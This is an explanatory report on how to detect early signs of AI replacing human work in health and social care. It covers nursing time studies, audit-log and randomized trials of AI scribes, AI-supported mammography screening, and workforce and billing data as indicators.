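# Early indicators of AI substitution in health and social care work

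## What substitution means in care work, and what makes a good early indicator

AI substitution in health and social care is the transfer of work from clinicians, care workers and their support staff to software, so that the same amount of care takes fewer human hours. An early indicator is a measure that changes before jobs disappear, such as the minutes nurses spend on records or the number of posts a hospital advertises. Governments, unions and employers want such measures because employment totals change late. Good indicators are hard to find because almost every candidate also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and because a care job combines tasks, only some of which software can do.

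A hospital nurse's shift is a good example of such a bundle. *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?* (Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which trained observers used a mobile app to time registered nurses' activities over 177 complete shifts on 13 medical and surgical wards in Italy between 2021 and 2024. Direct care, such as giving medicines, taking vital signs and washing patients, took about 45% of the recorded time. Indirect care, which included preparing medicines, keeping records, handing over to the next shift and talking to doctors, took about a quarter. Organisational work such as delegating and restocking took about a tenth. The remaining fifth or so went mostly on walking around the ward and on interruptions, with a small part for breaks. On these figures, reading and writing records, the part of the shift that language software can most plausibly take on,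 took roughly 9% of the total, or a little under 40 minutes in a seven-hour shift.

That share varies widely between studies. Ivziku and colleagues cite an American study of 767 nurses in which documentation took 35.3% of working time. A Welsh study put it at 10.6%, but counted some record-keeping under other headings, such as handover, according to *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals*. A tool that halved the time nurses spend on records would free less than 5% of a shift on the Italian figures and almost 18% on the American ones. These estimates may be too high, because nurses do several things at once. In *Exploring nurses' multitasking in clinical settings using a multimethod study*, about 40% of documentation time overlapped with another activity, and cutting a task that a nurse does alongside another may not free any time.

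Economists call this way of looking at work the task view of jobs. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version in which an employer gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. People and machines therefore compete for each task but complement each other across tasks, because the employer needs all of the tasks done. For example, even if a machine writes perfect notes, someone still has to turn the patient in bed. Automation reduces the need for workers in the tasks it takes over, while lower costs and newly created tasks can raise it elsewhere. The theory is less helpful on timing, because it compares the labour market before and after a change and skips the transition, which is the period an early indicator has to cover.

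The same software can also affect one job much more than another in the same workplace. In the American time-and-motion study *Understanding Nursing Workflow for Inpatient Education Delivery*, nurses spent 25% of their time charting, while patient care technicians on the same units spent 4%.

### Four outcomes from one tool

Substitution means that AI does a task a worker used to do, so the same amount of care needs fewer human hours. For example, a hospital's software might write nursing notes from patients' records, so that nurses no longer write them. If nurses still compose the notes but the software cuts the time for each from ten minutes to six, that is augmentation, in which AI helps workers do a task better or faster while they keep the task. Many real cases fall in between, because somebody has to check the software's draft, and checking is a new task.

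The effect on jobs depends on the hospital's staffing decisions. It may schedule fewer nursing hours or leave posts empty when people leave. This is displacement, meaning substitution that reduces hours, hires or jobs for a group of workers. Or it may keep every nurse and have them use the time saved to teach patients how to manage their medicines at home. This is reshaping, meaning the mix of tasks in the job changes while the number of jobs stays about the same. The software is the same in both cases, so knowing that staff use it isn't enough to tell which is happening.

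### Why saved time need not mean fewer hours

A simple identity keeps the possibilities apart:

human hours needed = volume of care × time per unit of care × share of that time supplied by people

An invented clinic has 10,000 visits a year, each needing 30 minutes of work, all done by staff, for a total of 5,000 hours. If AI cuts the time per visit by 10%, to 27 minutes, and visits rise by 4%, the clinic needs 4,680 staff hours, 6.4% fewer than before. If visits rise by 12%, it needs 5,040 hours, slightly more than before. The break-even point is a rise of about 11%. Staff hours would be the same in each case if visits still took 30 minutes but software supplied a tenth of that time, which would lower the third term of the identity instead of the second. Distinguishing augmentation from substitution therefore requires records of who, or what, did the task, not just total hours worked.

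A 12% rise in volume after a 10% saving would be unlikely in most industries, but it is more plausible in care because many people go without care they would use. The share of older people in England with council-funded long-term care fell from 8.2% in 2003/04 to 3.6% in 2023/24, according to an Institute for Government analysis in the regulator CQC's *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25*. Some of the people outside that 3.6% are healthy or pay for their own care, but probably not all. Demand for health care also tends to grow faster than household income, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, so any general gain in prosperity from AI would tend to increase demand too.

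Staff shortages also protect jobs when AI reduces the work. The NHS in England had 100,020 vacancies in the second quarter of 2025/26, or 6.7% of posts, according to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts. A hospital with 1,000 nursing posts and the same vacancy rate would have 933 nurses at work. If AI cut the hospital's required nursing hours by 6.4%, as in the first version of the clinic, it would need 936 nurses, still three more than it has. Nobody would lose a job, and the only change in the staffing data would be a fall in vacancies from 67 to three.

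However, unmet need leads to more care only if somebody pays for it. Axios' *The health care hiring boom is losing steam*, a report from early 2026, describes American hospitals bracing for nearly $1 trillion in cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some kinds of work also have no backlog of unmet need. A clinic sends one claim for a visit, however cheap claims become. In the report's clearest case, Revere Health, a physician-owned group in Utah, said it would lay off 177 employees and cited a partnership with a company that automates claims processing.

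### Who the workers are

The balance between saved time and extra volume thus differs across a large and varied workforce. In the United States, private employers in health care and social assistance had 24.0 million payroll jobs in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Hospitals accounted for 5.8 million of these, physicians' offices for 3.1 million, home health care for 1.9 million, and nursing and residential care facilities for 3.5 million. Social assistance had another 5.4 million, including 1.1 million in child care. The Bureau sorts jobs by the employer's industry, so the hospital figure includes surgeons, cleaners and billing clerks, and the table has no separate figure for social workers. The count also excludes self-employed people and carers whom households employ directly.

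England counts staff in different parts of its health and care system separately, and in different units. In June 2026 the NHS (2026) had 1,370,441 full-time equivalent staff in its trusts and other core organisations, or 1,536,637 people. Professionally qualified clinical staff made up 55% of the full-time equivalents, and support, administrative and other staff made up the rest. This total leaves out general practice, which had about 140,000 full-time equivalent staff in March 2026, according to Wessex LMCs' *NHSE General Practice and Secondary Care Workforce Mar 2026* (2026), a summary from a group of local medical committees. Of these, 28,907 were GPs and 76,498, more than half, were managers and administrative staff. Adult social care, which covers care homes and care in people's own homes, is larger than the NHS by number of posts, with 1.59 million filled posts in 2025/26, according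 to Tomorrow's Care's *The Care Workers' Charity Responds to Skills for Care's Latest Workforce Report*. Registered nurses hold about 36,000 of those posts, Nursing in Practice reports. These totals do not show social workers separately.

AI will probably affect the hours of a GP receptionist, who works mostly with words and appointments, long before those of a home carer, who washes, dresses and feeds people. A single total for "health and care jobs" would obscure this difference.

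### From licence to headcount

When a tool reduces jobs, the change usually happens in steps. An employer licenses the tool, staff use it, it saves time, output changes, and then hiring, hours and headcount change, in that order. Each kind of data covers a different part of this sequence.

| Step | What changes | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licence | The employer pays for a tool | Contracts, surveys of employers |
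| 2. Use | Staff open it during their work | Software logs, surveys of staff |
| 3. Time | A task takes fewer minutes | Audit logs, observed shifts |
| 4. Output | Staff see more patients, or go home earlier | Billing and visit records |
| 5. Hiring | The employer advertises fewer or different posts | Job vacancies, hiring plans |
| 6. Hours | Rosters shrink | Payrolls, staffing records |
| 7. Headcount | People leave without replacement, or lose their jobs | Official employment statistics, layoff notices |

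An audit log is an electronic health record's time-stamped list of what each user does. Exposure scores estimate how far AI could do the tasks of an occupation, or how far workers already use it for them. They belong before the first step because most of them describe what is possible rather than what any particular employer has done.

Hours change before headcount partly because of how statisticians count jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll figures include anyone paid for any part of the pay period, even one hour, so a home care agency could halve every carer's week without changing its headcount. Hiring changes earlier still because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing the person in it.

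The steps usually happen in this order, but employers can depart from it. A hospital may freeze recruitment because it expects savings that its new software has not yet produced, so that step 5 comes before step 3. The sequence can also stop at any step. A licence gives the earliest warning, but it may lead only to augmentation or reshaping, or the tool may go unused. A fall in headcount comes too late to serve as a warning.

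### What to ask of an indicator

Lead time, the interval between an indicator's first clear movement and the job change it signals, is only one of several tests of a good indicator. Sensitivity is the proportion of employers displacing staff for which the indicator moves, and specificity is the proportion of other employers for which it stays still. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because it flags more real cases but also more false ones.

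Most measures fail because they can't reliably attribute changes to AI. An analysis of research on AI and jobs from the think tank Brookings describes a study in which job postings fell further in occupations more exposed to AI. But the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better. Over-hiring in the pandemic, dependence on immigrant workers and suitability for remote work can also vary with an occupation's exposure to AI, so their effects can be mistaken for AI's. In health care, public budgets are another possible explanation.

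Detail by job title matters because gains in one group hide losses in another. Total staff in English NHS trusts and core organisations fell by only 0.3% in the year to June 2026, while the number of qualified clinical staff rose by 1.9%. Subtracting clinical staff from the total shows that the rest of the workforce shrank by about 18,200 full-time equivalents, or 2.9%. Those losses were in the administrative and support jobs where one would look for AI substitution first, but the figures don't show whether AI caused them. HSJ's *NHS ends 12 years of staffing growth* attributes the overall decline to cuts in support and back-office roles and a sharp slowdown in clinical recruitment, and budget pressure can lead to such cuts as easily as software can.

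Figures published sooner are less reliable. The NHS now publishes its staff numbers eight weeks after the end of the month, down from twelve. US payroll figures come out within days and are later revised. In early November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of September's job growth across the whole economy from 29,000 to 60,000. A month later it cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The same December report put health care's gain for November at 17,000 jobs, against a monthly average of 31,000 over the year to October. That slowdown is too uncertain to treat as a sign of AI substitution until at least the two monthly revisions that follow every first estimate.

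Finally, a good early indicator should be hard for employers to distort, whether to mislead others or to flatter themselves. Brookings warns that employers under pressure to show that they are using AI have an incentive to over-credit it for their decisions, because a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people. Revere Health's explanation of its 177 job cuts may be accurate, but it comes from the employer and could reflect the same incentive. Employers may also understate AI's role. Almost 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike in early 2026 with safeguards around AI among their demands, Axios reported, and a hospital in such a dispute has a strong reason to keep quiet about what its software replaces. Measures that staff generate in the course of ordinary work, such as audit logs, are harder to distort.

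These data do not exist everywhere. Research therefore concentrates where data are available, a problem Brookings calls "streetlamp bias." Hospital nurses' work is recorded in time-stamped clicks, but many home carers leave few such records, so a lack of signals from home care may only reflect a lack of measurement.

### Why most alarms will be false at first

Even an indicator with high sensitivity and specificity can mislead while displacement is rare. If 5% of 1,000 employers are displacing staff with AI, an indicator with 80% sensitivity will flag 40 of those 50. With 90% specificity, it will also wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged employers, about 30%, are then displacing staff. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises with any indicator of something uncommon.

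Raising sensitivity until the alarm caught all 50 displacing employers would increase the share of alarms that are true only to 34%. Raising specificity from 90% to 98% would cut false alarms from 95 to 19 and bring that share to 68%. An early-warning system therefore gains more from ruling out other causes than from catching every case. The absence of an alarm is already informative, since only 10 of the 865 employers without one are displacing anyone.

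Combining indicators can reduce false alarms. If a second indicator of the same quality were applied to the 135 employers that set off the first, and its errors were independent, about 77% of the employers that set off both would be true cases. Independence is a strong assumption, however. A hospital that loses funding may advertise fewer posts and cut hours in the same quarter, setting off both a vacancy alarm and a payroll alarm with no AI involved. Two alarms with a common cause provide little more evidence than one. An audit log showing that the same hospital's staff spend less time on the tasks its software does would add more evidence to a payroll alarm, because a funding cut would not obviously cause that change.

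## Time records: how AI changes the hours spent on tasks

Audit logs are the best record of how an AI tool changes the time a task takes. Hospitals and clinics already keep them for legal and security reasons, so the logs cover the months before and after a tool arrives. Most research using them concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to check and sign.

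### How a log becomes a measure

A raw log might show a doctor opening a note at 10:02 and signing it at 10:09. The doctor may have left the note open in between and gone to see a patient, so researchers count only active time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic, the American company whose record system most of the large scribe studies rely on, stops the clock after five seconds without activity.

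Researchers then sort the active time by type. Documentation time covers reading, writing and editing notes. Total record time adds time spent on orders, test results, messages and reviewing old records. After-hours time, often called "work outside work", is the part of total record time that falls outside the working day.

Doctors who hold more clinics write more notes, so researchers divide each total by the hours a doctor is scheduled to see patients. A doctor with 20 scheduled hours a week who spends 400 minutes of that week on notes has a documentation time of 20 minutes per scheduled hour, or 160 minutes per eight scheduled hours. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) reports a similar average at five American academic centres, where clinicians who later received an AI scribe had been spending 2.68 hours on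 documentation per eight scheduled hours. Their total record time was 7.36 hours per eight scheduled hours, about half of it outside scheduled hours.

Dividing by scheduled hours has drawbacks. The measure falls if a clinic lengthens its appointments without adding patients, even if nobody uses AI. It is also erratic for doctors with few scheduled hours. A doctor who sees patients for one hour in a week and spends three hours finishing old notes has 24 hours of documentation per eight scheduled hours.

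Another problem with after-hours time is that studies start counting it at different times. Suppose a doctor's last appointment ends at 4 p.m. and the doctor writes notes from 4:15 to 5:15. Rotenstein and colleagues count time outside scheduled hours, which would include the full 60 minutes. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), extends the working day to 30 minutes after the last appointment, so it would count 45. A Massachusetts study described in I.M. Matters (2025) starts after-hours time at 5:30 p.m. on weekdays, so it would count none.

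### Observers and surveys

Time-and-motion studies, such as the Italian study of nurses' shifts, use observers instead of logs. They are expensive and small, but they capture work done away from the keyboard. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine family doctors in Toronto as each saw four simulated patients, two with an AI scribe and two without. Charting took 329 seconds per consultation (36.3% of its length) without the scribe and 100 seconds (11.2%) with it.

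The scribe cut charting by 229 seconds, but the whole consultation, including the time to finish the note, was only 62 seconds shorter (861 seconds, down from 923), a difference that could easily be chance with so few doctors. The study counted only typing, handwriting and pasting as charting, which left out the time doctors spent scrolling through the draft, which rose from 10 seconds to 40, and the 29 seconds they waited for it to appear. The time between the end of the conversation and the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209, though this increase was borderline statistically significant.

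Audit logs may somewhat overstate the time that AI scribes save. Doctors are active almost continuously while typing, but may not touch the keyboard for half a minute while reading a draft. A log that stops counting after five seconds without activity therefore records nearly all of the typing that a scribe removes, but perhaps only some of the reading that it adds.

Surveys are cheaper and can reach workers whose work is barely recorded in logs, but people are poor judges of how long their own work takes.

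### Why a comparison group matters

Note-writing times change even where nobody introduces AI. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025) reviews six early studies, one of which covered 3,442 doctors. Among those who used an AI scribe, time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per consultation, but it also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among doctors in the same organisation who did not use one. The scribe therefore accounts for at most the difference between the two falls, which is 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds. Because the published averages have only one decimal place, the true difference could be anywhere between almost nothing and 24 seconds.

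Non-users can speed up because a clinic introduces better templates, patients have simpler problems in some months, or doctors get used to a new record system. These changes affect users too.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also make the estimated time saving from an AI scribe larger. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe with 6,772 colleagues who did not, at five centres that introduced the tools between June 2023 and August 2025. Most of the clinicians were senior doctors, and the rest were doctors in training, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Adopters' documentation time fell by about seven minutes per eight scheduled hours, from 2.68 to 2.57 hours, while non-adopters' time rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours over the same period.

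A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. Applied to these raw averages, it gives a saving of 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes, twice the saving calculated from the adopters' figures alone. The raw averages are crude because each centre's "after" period begins when its first clinician adopted a scribe, even for clinicians who adopted much later. Rotenstein and colleagues' full model uses each clinician's adoption date and adjusts for the month, the number of visits and each clinician's habits. It estimates a saving of 16.0 minutes per eight scheduled hours (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), or 10% of documentation time.

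Total record time fell by less, 13.4 minutes (9.1 to 17.7), or 3%. Clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, such as checking earlier notes or answering patients' messages. But the two ranges overlap, so the 2.6-minute gap may be due to chance.

The savings were larger in some groups. In primary care, adopters spent 26.9 fewer minutes on documentation and 25.0 fewer in the record overall. In surgical specialties, they spent only 7.0 fewer minutes on documentation, and total record time did not clearly change. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation, but only 32% of adopters used it that much. These heavy users are probably the clinicians for whom the scribe works best, because people who find a tool useful are more likely to keep using it. Other clinicians may therefore save less, even with more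 practice.

### What happens when chance decides who gets the tool

At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to adopt an AI scribe. A doctor who volunteers may have an unusually heavy load of notes, or may be about to change working habits for other reasons. Subtracting the non-adopters' change removes any fixed difference between the groups, but not a difference in how their hours would have changed without the scribe. Random assignment deals with this problem, and two randomised trials of AI scribes can be compared with the JAMA result.

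*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), by Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA, reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to use one of two commercial AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while the control group's fell by 18 seconds. Relative to the control group, Nabla reduced time per note by 9.5%, with the estimate ranging from 1.8% to 17.2%. The reduction for DAX users was only 1.7%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

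The doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, but the trial averaged its results over all their visits. If Nabla's net saving of 23 seconds came entirely from the visits in which doctors used it, the saving was about 78 seconds in each of those visits.

Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin that randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using the scribe in one of three waves. The main aim was to measure burnout and professional fulfilment, but the researchers also found that time in notes fell by 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day (15 to 26 minutes). These clinicians used the tool for a median of 71% of notes, far more than those at UCLA. To take part, they had to be willing to use it and to see at least 20 patients a week, so the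 average doctor might save less.

Emergency departments have faster turnover and more interruptions than clinics. Preiksaitis and colleagues studied 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department between February 2025 and March 2026, when its 100 senior doctors decided patient by patient whether to use an AI scribe. They used it in 18.2% of visits and tended to choose easier ones. Telemedicine consultations made up 30% of the visits with a scribe and 10% of the others. After adjusting for patients' age and urgency, the number of diagnoses, the area of the department and each doctor's usual pace, the researchers found that notes took 72.6 seconds less with the scribe, a reduction of 28%.

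The saving could still arise because doctors switched the scribe on for patients who were simple in ways the data don't capture. If so, the same visits should also have needed less time for tasks the scribe does not do, such as entering orders and answering messages. For the most part they did not, which is good evidence that the saving is real. The effect also vanished when each doctor's visits were randomly relabelled as "scribe" or "no scribe". This second check rules out luck but not selection, because random relabelling also breaks any link between the scribe and easier patients.

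Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that a doctor who used the scribe for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes. At the rate doctors actually used it, they would save a little over four minutes per shift. This gap between the time saved per use and per worker explains much of the disagreement between studies.

Pooled estimates differ widely. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, puts the effect on documentation time at −0.24 standard deviations (range −1.10 to +0.61) and rates the evidence as low-certainty. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a 2026 review by Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, cites a pooled figure of −0.72 (range −0.99 to −0.45).

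A standard deviation measures how much clinicians differ from one another. Among adopters in the five-centre study it was 1.76 hours, so the average saving of 0.72 standard deviations would have been 76 minutes per eight scheduled hours there, almost five times what Rotenstein and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because studies calculate the spread in different ways, but the average is probably so far above the result of the largest controlled study partly because it includes small studies of enthusiastic users. UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* reports a result in between, with users spending over 15% less time writing notes than non-users with similar habits, specialties and clinic volumes.

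### After-hours time

Doctors often say they want AI scribes so they can stop writing notes in the evening. The logged evidence that they do stop is weaker than the evidence on documentation time.

| Study | What counts as after-hours | Change with the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Outside scheduled hours, or on days with none | 3.1 minutes less per eight scheduled hours, not statistically significant |
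| Afshar and Baumann | Work outside work, scaled to an eight-hour day | 0.19 hours less, not statistically significant without extreme values |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | Documentation after the end of the shift | 9.1 seconds more per visit |
| *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* | More than 30 minutes before the first or after the last appointment, or on days with none | From 20.0 to 17.4 minutes per scheduled hour, without a comparison group |

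The fall in after-hours work in the Wisconsin study depended on a few extreme values. Afshar and Baumann found that scaling the data to an eight-hour day had created these values, and when they removed the top 3%, the fall was no longer significant. Their estimate for time in notes held up in a similar check. The JAMA result also depended on the method, since one alternative estimate did show a significant fall.

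Timing may explain part of the disagreement. At Providence, a health system based in Washington state, after-hours documentation did not fall at first but later declined steadily, according to AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence's ambient AI*. The researchers thought clinicians initially checked their notes in the evening and did so less as the tool became part of their routine. The most reliable estimates in the five-centre study cover only the first five months after adoption, which may be too short to show such a decline.

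After-hours time is a less useful early indicator of job loss than time in the working day. Most salaried doctors receive no extra pay for finishing notes at home, so if an AI scribe reduces that work, their employer has no paid hours to cut.

### What doctors feel and what the logs record

The UCSF study tested whether doctors know how much time a scribe saves them. It followed 310 doctors who chose to adopt a scribe in the two months from December 2024, and 252 of them answered a survey about 90 days later. Of these, 86.5% said the tool had reduced their documentation time, 32.5% significantly and 54.0% somewhat. The researchers compared each answer with the change in that doctor's logged time between the 12 weeks before adoption and 12 weeks that began after a month of getting used to the tool.

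Doctors' reported time savings barely matched the changes in their logged documentation time. Each extra minute of documentation per scheduled hour was associated with 2.5% lower odds of reporting a bigger saving (odds ratio 0.975). The confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.01, so the data are consistent with no relationship. The estimated chance of answering "significantly decreases" was 31.1% for a doctor whose logged time had not changed and 42.5% for one who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, which is a very large saving.

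There may be a weak relationship that a larger study would detect. The researchers left out the ten doctors who thought they had lost time by using the tool, because there were too few to analyse, and so many of the rest gave similar answers that there was little variation to explain. Even so, a survey is of little use for measuring time if it cannot reliably distinguish a doctor who saved nothing from one who saved a third of every hour.

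Doctors who report saving time with AI scribes are probably noticing a real drop in effort rather than in minutes. They no longer have to remember a conversation while writing it up, and that can feel like saving time. Burnout also seems to fall by more than the minutes saved would predict. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-centre study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the study's modest time savings were unlikely to account fully for the drop in burnout that other studies had found.

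Surveys of scribe users are therefore weak evidence of saved time. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK GPs, 80% of the 141 respondents who used such tools said they spent less time creating documentation. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, clinicians at several American centres who had used a scribe for 30 days reported spending less time on after-hours documentation, with an average fall of 0.90 hours according to HealthDay. But logged changes in after-hours work are mostly close to zero.

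Logs without a comparison group can mislead too. The UCSF doctors' documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, or about 39 minutes per eight hours. This was more than twice the saving in the five-centre study, to which UCSF also contributed data. In weeks when the UCSF doctors used the scribe more, they spent less time on documentation, by half a minute per scheduled hour for each additional 10% of visits. Since the average doctor used the scribe in 58.7% of visits, that implies a saving of about 23 minutes per eight hours, much closer to the controlled estimates. Doctors who had been slowest at writing notes gained the most.

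### The scribes who were people

A doctor's log contains only the doctor's own time. Before AI, some doctors had a human scribe who sat in the room or listened remotely and wrote the note. Scribes do the work closest to what the software does, but the studies' main results don't include their hours.

At Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 as the health system expanded its AI scribe to 556 clinicians, according to a presentation by Afshar and Baumann. Costs fell by $4.4 million, and the health system plans to use some of those savings to help pay for the AI scribe. The presentation does not report how many scribes lost work, but paid human hours fell while the clinic's notes still got written, which is substitution.

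The way researchers design log studies makes it hard to detect when AI replaces human scribes. Preiksaitis and colleagues excluded visits with human scribes so that they could compare the software with doctors who wrote their own notes. The Wisconsin trial excluded clinicians who were unwilling to give up their human scribe. At UCSF, about 15% of doctors had a human scribe before the AI arrived. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a study of two emergency departments in which human scribes cut documentation time by 36%. A doctor who switches from a human scribe to AI might therefore save no time, or even lose some. In that case, the logs would show no savings in the clinics where scribes had lost work to AI.

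Some employers use both AI and human scribes. I.M. Matters describes a Massachusetts programme in which AI drafted the note and a remote human scribe reviewed and finished it. A researcher would have to time the scribes to find out whether AI reduces their hours there.

### Mammograms: a clinical task that software took over

Doctors must still read, correct and sign the documents that AI scribes draft, but in breast screening, software has taken over a whole piece of clinical work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently, so that one can catch what the other misses. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either this standard double reading or AI-supported screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

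The software gave each mammogram a risk score. Lund University explains that the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and that the software also marked suspicious areas for them to examine. In most cases, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two.

ONS Voice reports interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists did 83,231 readings in the standard group and 46,345 in the AI group, 44% fewer. The groups were almost the same size, so this is 2.08 readings per woman with double reading and 1.16 with AI. The AI group had 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women and the standard group had 5.1, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both.

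*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's full results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. These matter because detecting more cancers at screening does not guarantee that fewer are missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group (HealthDay, 2026). This was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading, which the trial was designed to test.

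In the identity relating human hours to the volume of care, a scribe mostly lowers the time per visit, while the mammography software lowers the share of readings that people do. The mammography trial provides much stronger evidence of substitution than any of the scribe studies because it was large and randomized, and because its count of readings does not depend on people's impressions of how busy they were.

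The 44% fall is in the number of readings, and the fall in hours is likely to be smaller. The software sent low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two, so the readings it removed were probably quicker than average. Breast radiologists also take biopsies and examine women whom the programme calls back. For a radiologist who spends half the week reading screening mammograms, even a 44% cut in reading time would free about a fifth of the week.

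Jessie Gommers, the lead author, said that the study did not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram, according to AJMC. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so a screening programme may use the time saved to clear a backlog. Vacancy data are needed to tell whether hospitals hire fewer radiologists.

### Nurses and social workers

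The scribe studies measured doctors and, in smaller numbers, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who hold their own clinics in the United States. In the five-centre study, those two professions together saved more time than senior doctors. Per eight scheduled hours, adopters among them spent 27.6 fewer minutes on documentation and 39.3 fewer in the record overall, though there were only 198 of them. This result does not carry over to nurses on hospital wards.

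Ward nurses mostly record measurements, medicines and checks, entering them throughout the shift and often while doing something else. Software has no single conversation to turn into a note, and charting time can't be divided by scheduled patient hours because ward nurses have none. A comparable measure would be active charting minutes per patient per shift, measured on wards with the tool and on similar wards without it. It would have to allow for multitasking.

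Some hospitals also move charting from one nurse to another. In virtual nursing, a nurse on a video link carries out admission or discharge interviews so that the bedside nurse can attend to physical care. Sossong and colleagues cite a study in emergency departments where remote nurses left an average of 0.2 fields incomplete per admission assessment, compared with 0.4 for in-person assessments. In audit logs, the bedside nurse's charting time would fall sharply, and a researcher might well mistake this for AI substitution when another nurse is doing the work. Adding up the time of every user who writes in the same patient's record would avoid this mistake.

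Measurement is even harder in social work. A social worker may visit someone at home, take notes on paper and write up the assessment days later in the council's case-recording system, between calls about other cases. Active time in that system covers only part of the work. Councils could compare teams with and without an AI note-taking tool on the time from visit to finished assessment and the active time spent on each assessment. A survey asking social workers whether the tool saves them time would be much easier to run, but the UCSF result is a good reason not to rely on one.

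### From shorter tasks to jobs

Because logs accumulate daily, a health system can see a change within weeks of introducing a tool. Wisconsin's team checks measures of documentation and scribe use every two weeks, testing for sudden shifts against a comparison group. It does this partly because the vendor can update the software without notice, so a scribe may behave differently in week 15 than in week 2. When a test flags a shift, the team looks for the cause. The same system could detect a drop in the time spent on a task, as long as the comparison group is sound.

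Time saved on a task is much weaker evidence about jobs. Take a clinic with 30 doctors who each save 16 minutes of documentation per eight-hour clinic day, the five-centre average. Together they save eight hours, or one doctor's clinic day. But a doctor who sees 20 patients a day saves less than a minute per patient, so the clinic can use the savings to manage with 29 doctors only if it shortens appointments or adds some to each doctor's day. If it does neither, doctors will spend the time on messages or talking to patients, or go home a little earlier.

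The time saved in mammography is easier to turn into fewer working hours because AI removes whole readings, so a screening programme can schedule fewer of them. The same was true of Wisconsin's remote scribes, whose only task was writing notes. Work that fills an entire session or job is therefore more exposed to substitution than work that takes a few minutes of each visit, even when the percentage saving is the same.

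Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure how clinicians used the time they saved. They found that adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week, and visit and billing records can show whether that small increase accounts for the saved time.

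## Visit and billing records: where the saved time goes

Clinicians can use the time an AI scribe saves for more visits, longer visits or rest, or employers can use it to cut staff. Visit and billing records help to distinguish these outcomes. If each clinician completes more visits and demand stays the same, the employer needs fewer clinicians. If the number of visits per clinician doesn't change, the time has probably gone to patients or rest, and no jobs are at risk yet.

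A hospital can count its own visits within days, but researchers who rely on insurers' claims wait much longer. Caroline Pearson, head of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, told Axios in 2026 that there was not yet good data for 2025.

### Visits, levels and work units

Visit volume is the number of appointments a clinician completes in a week or month. Complexity also matters because American insurers pay more for harder visits. The doctor, or a coder working from the doctor's note, assigns each office visit a level from 1 to 5 based on how difficult the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. A patient with several chronic conditions might justify level 4, and a severely ill patient level 5. The note is the insurer's main evidence for the level.

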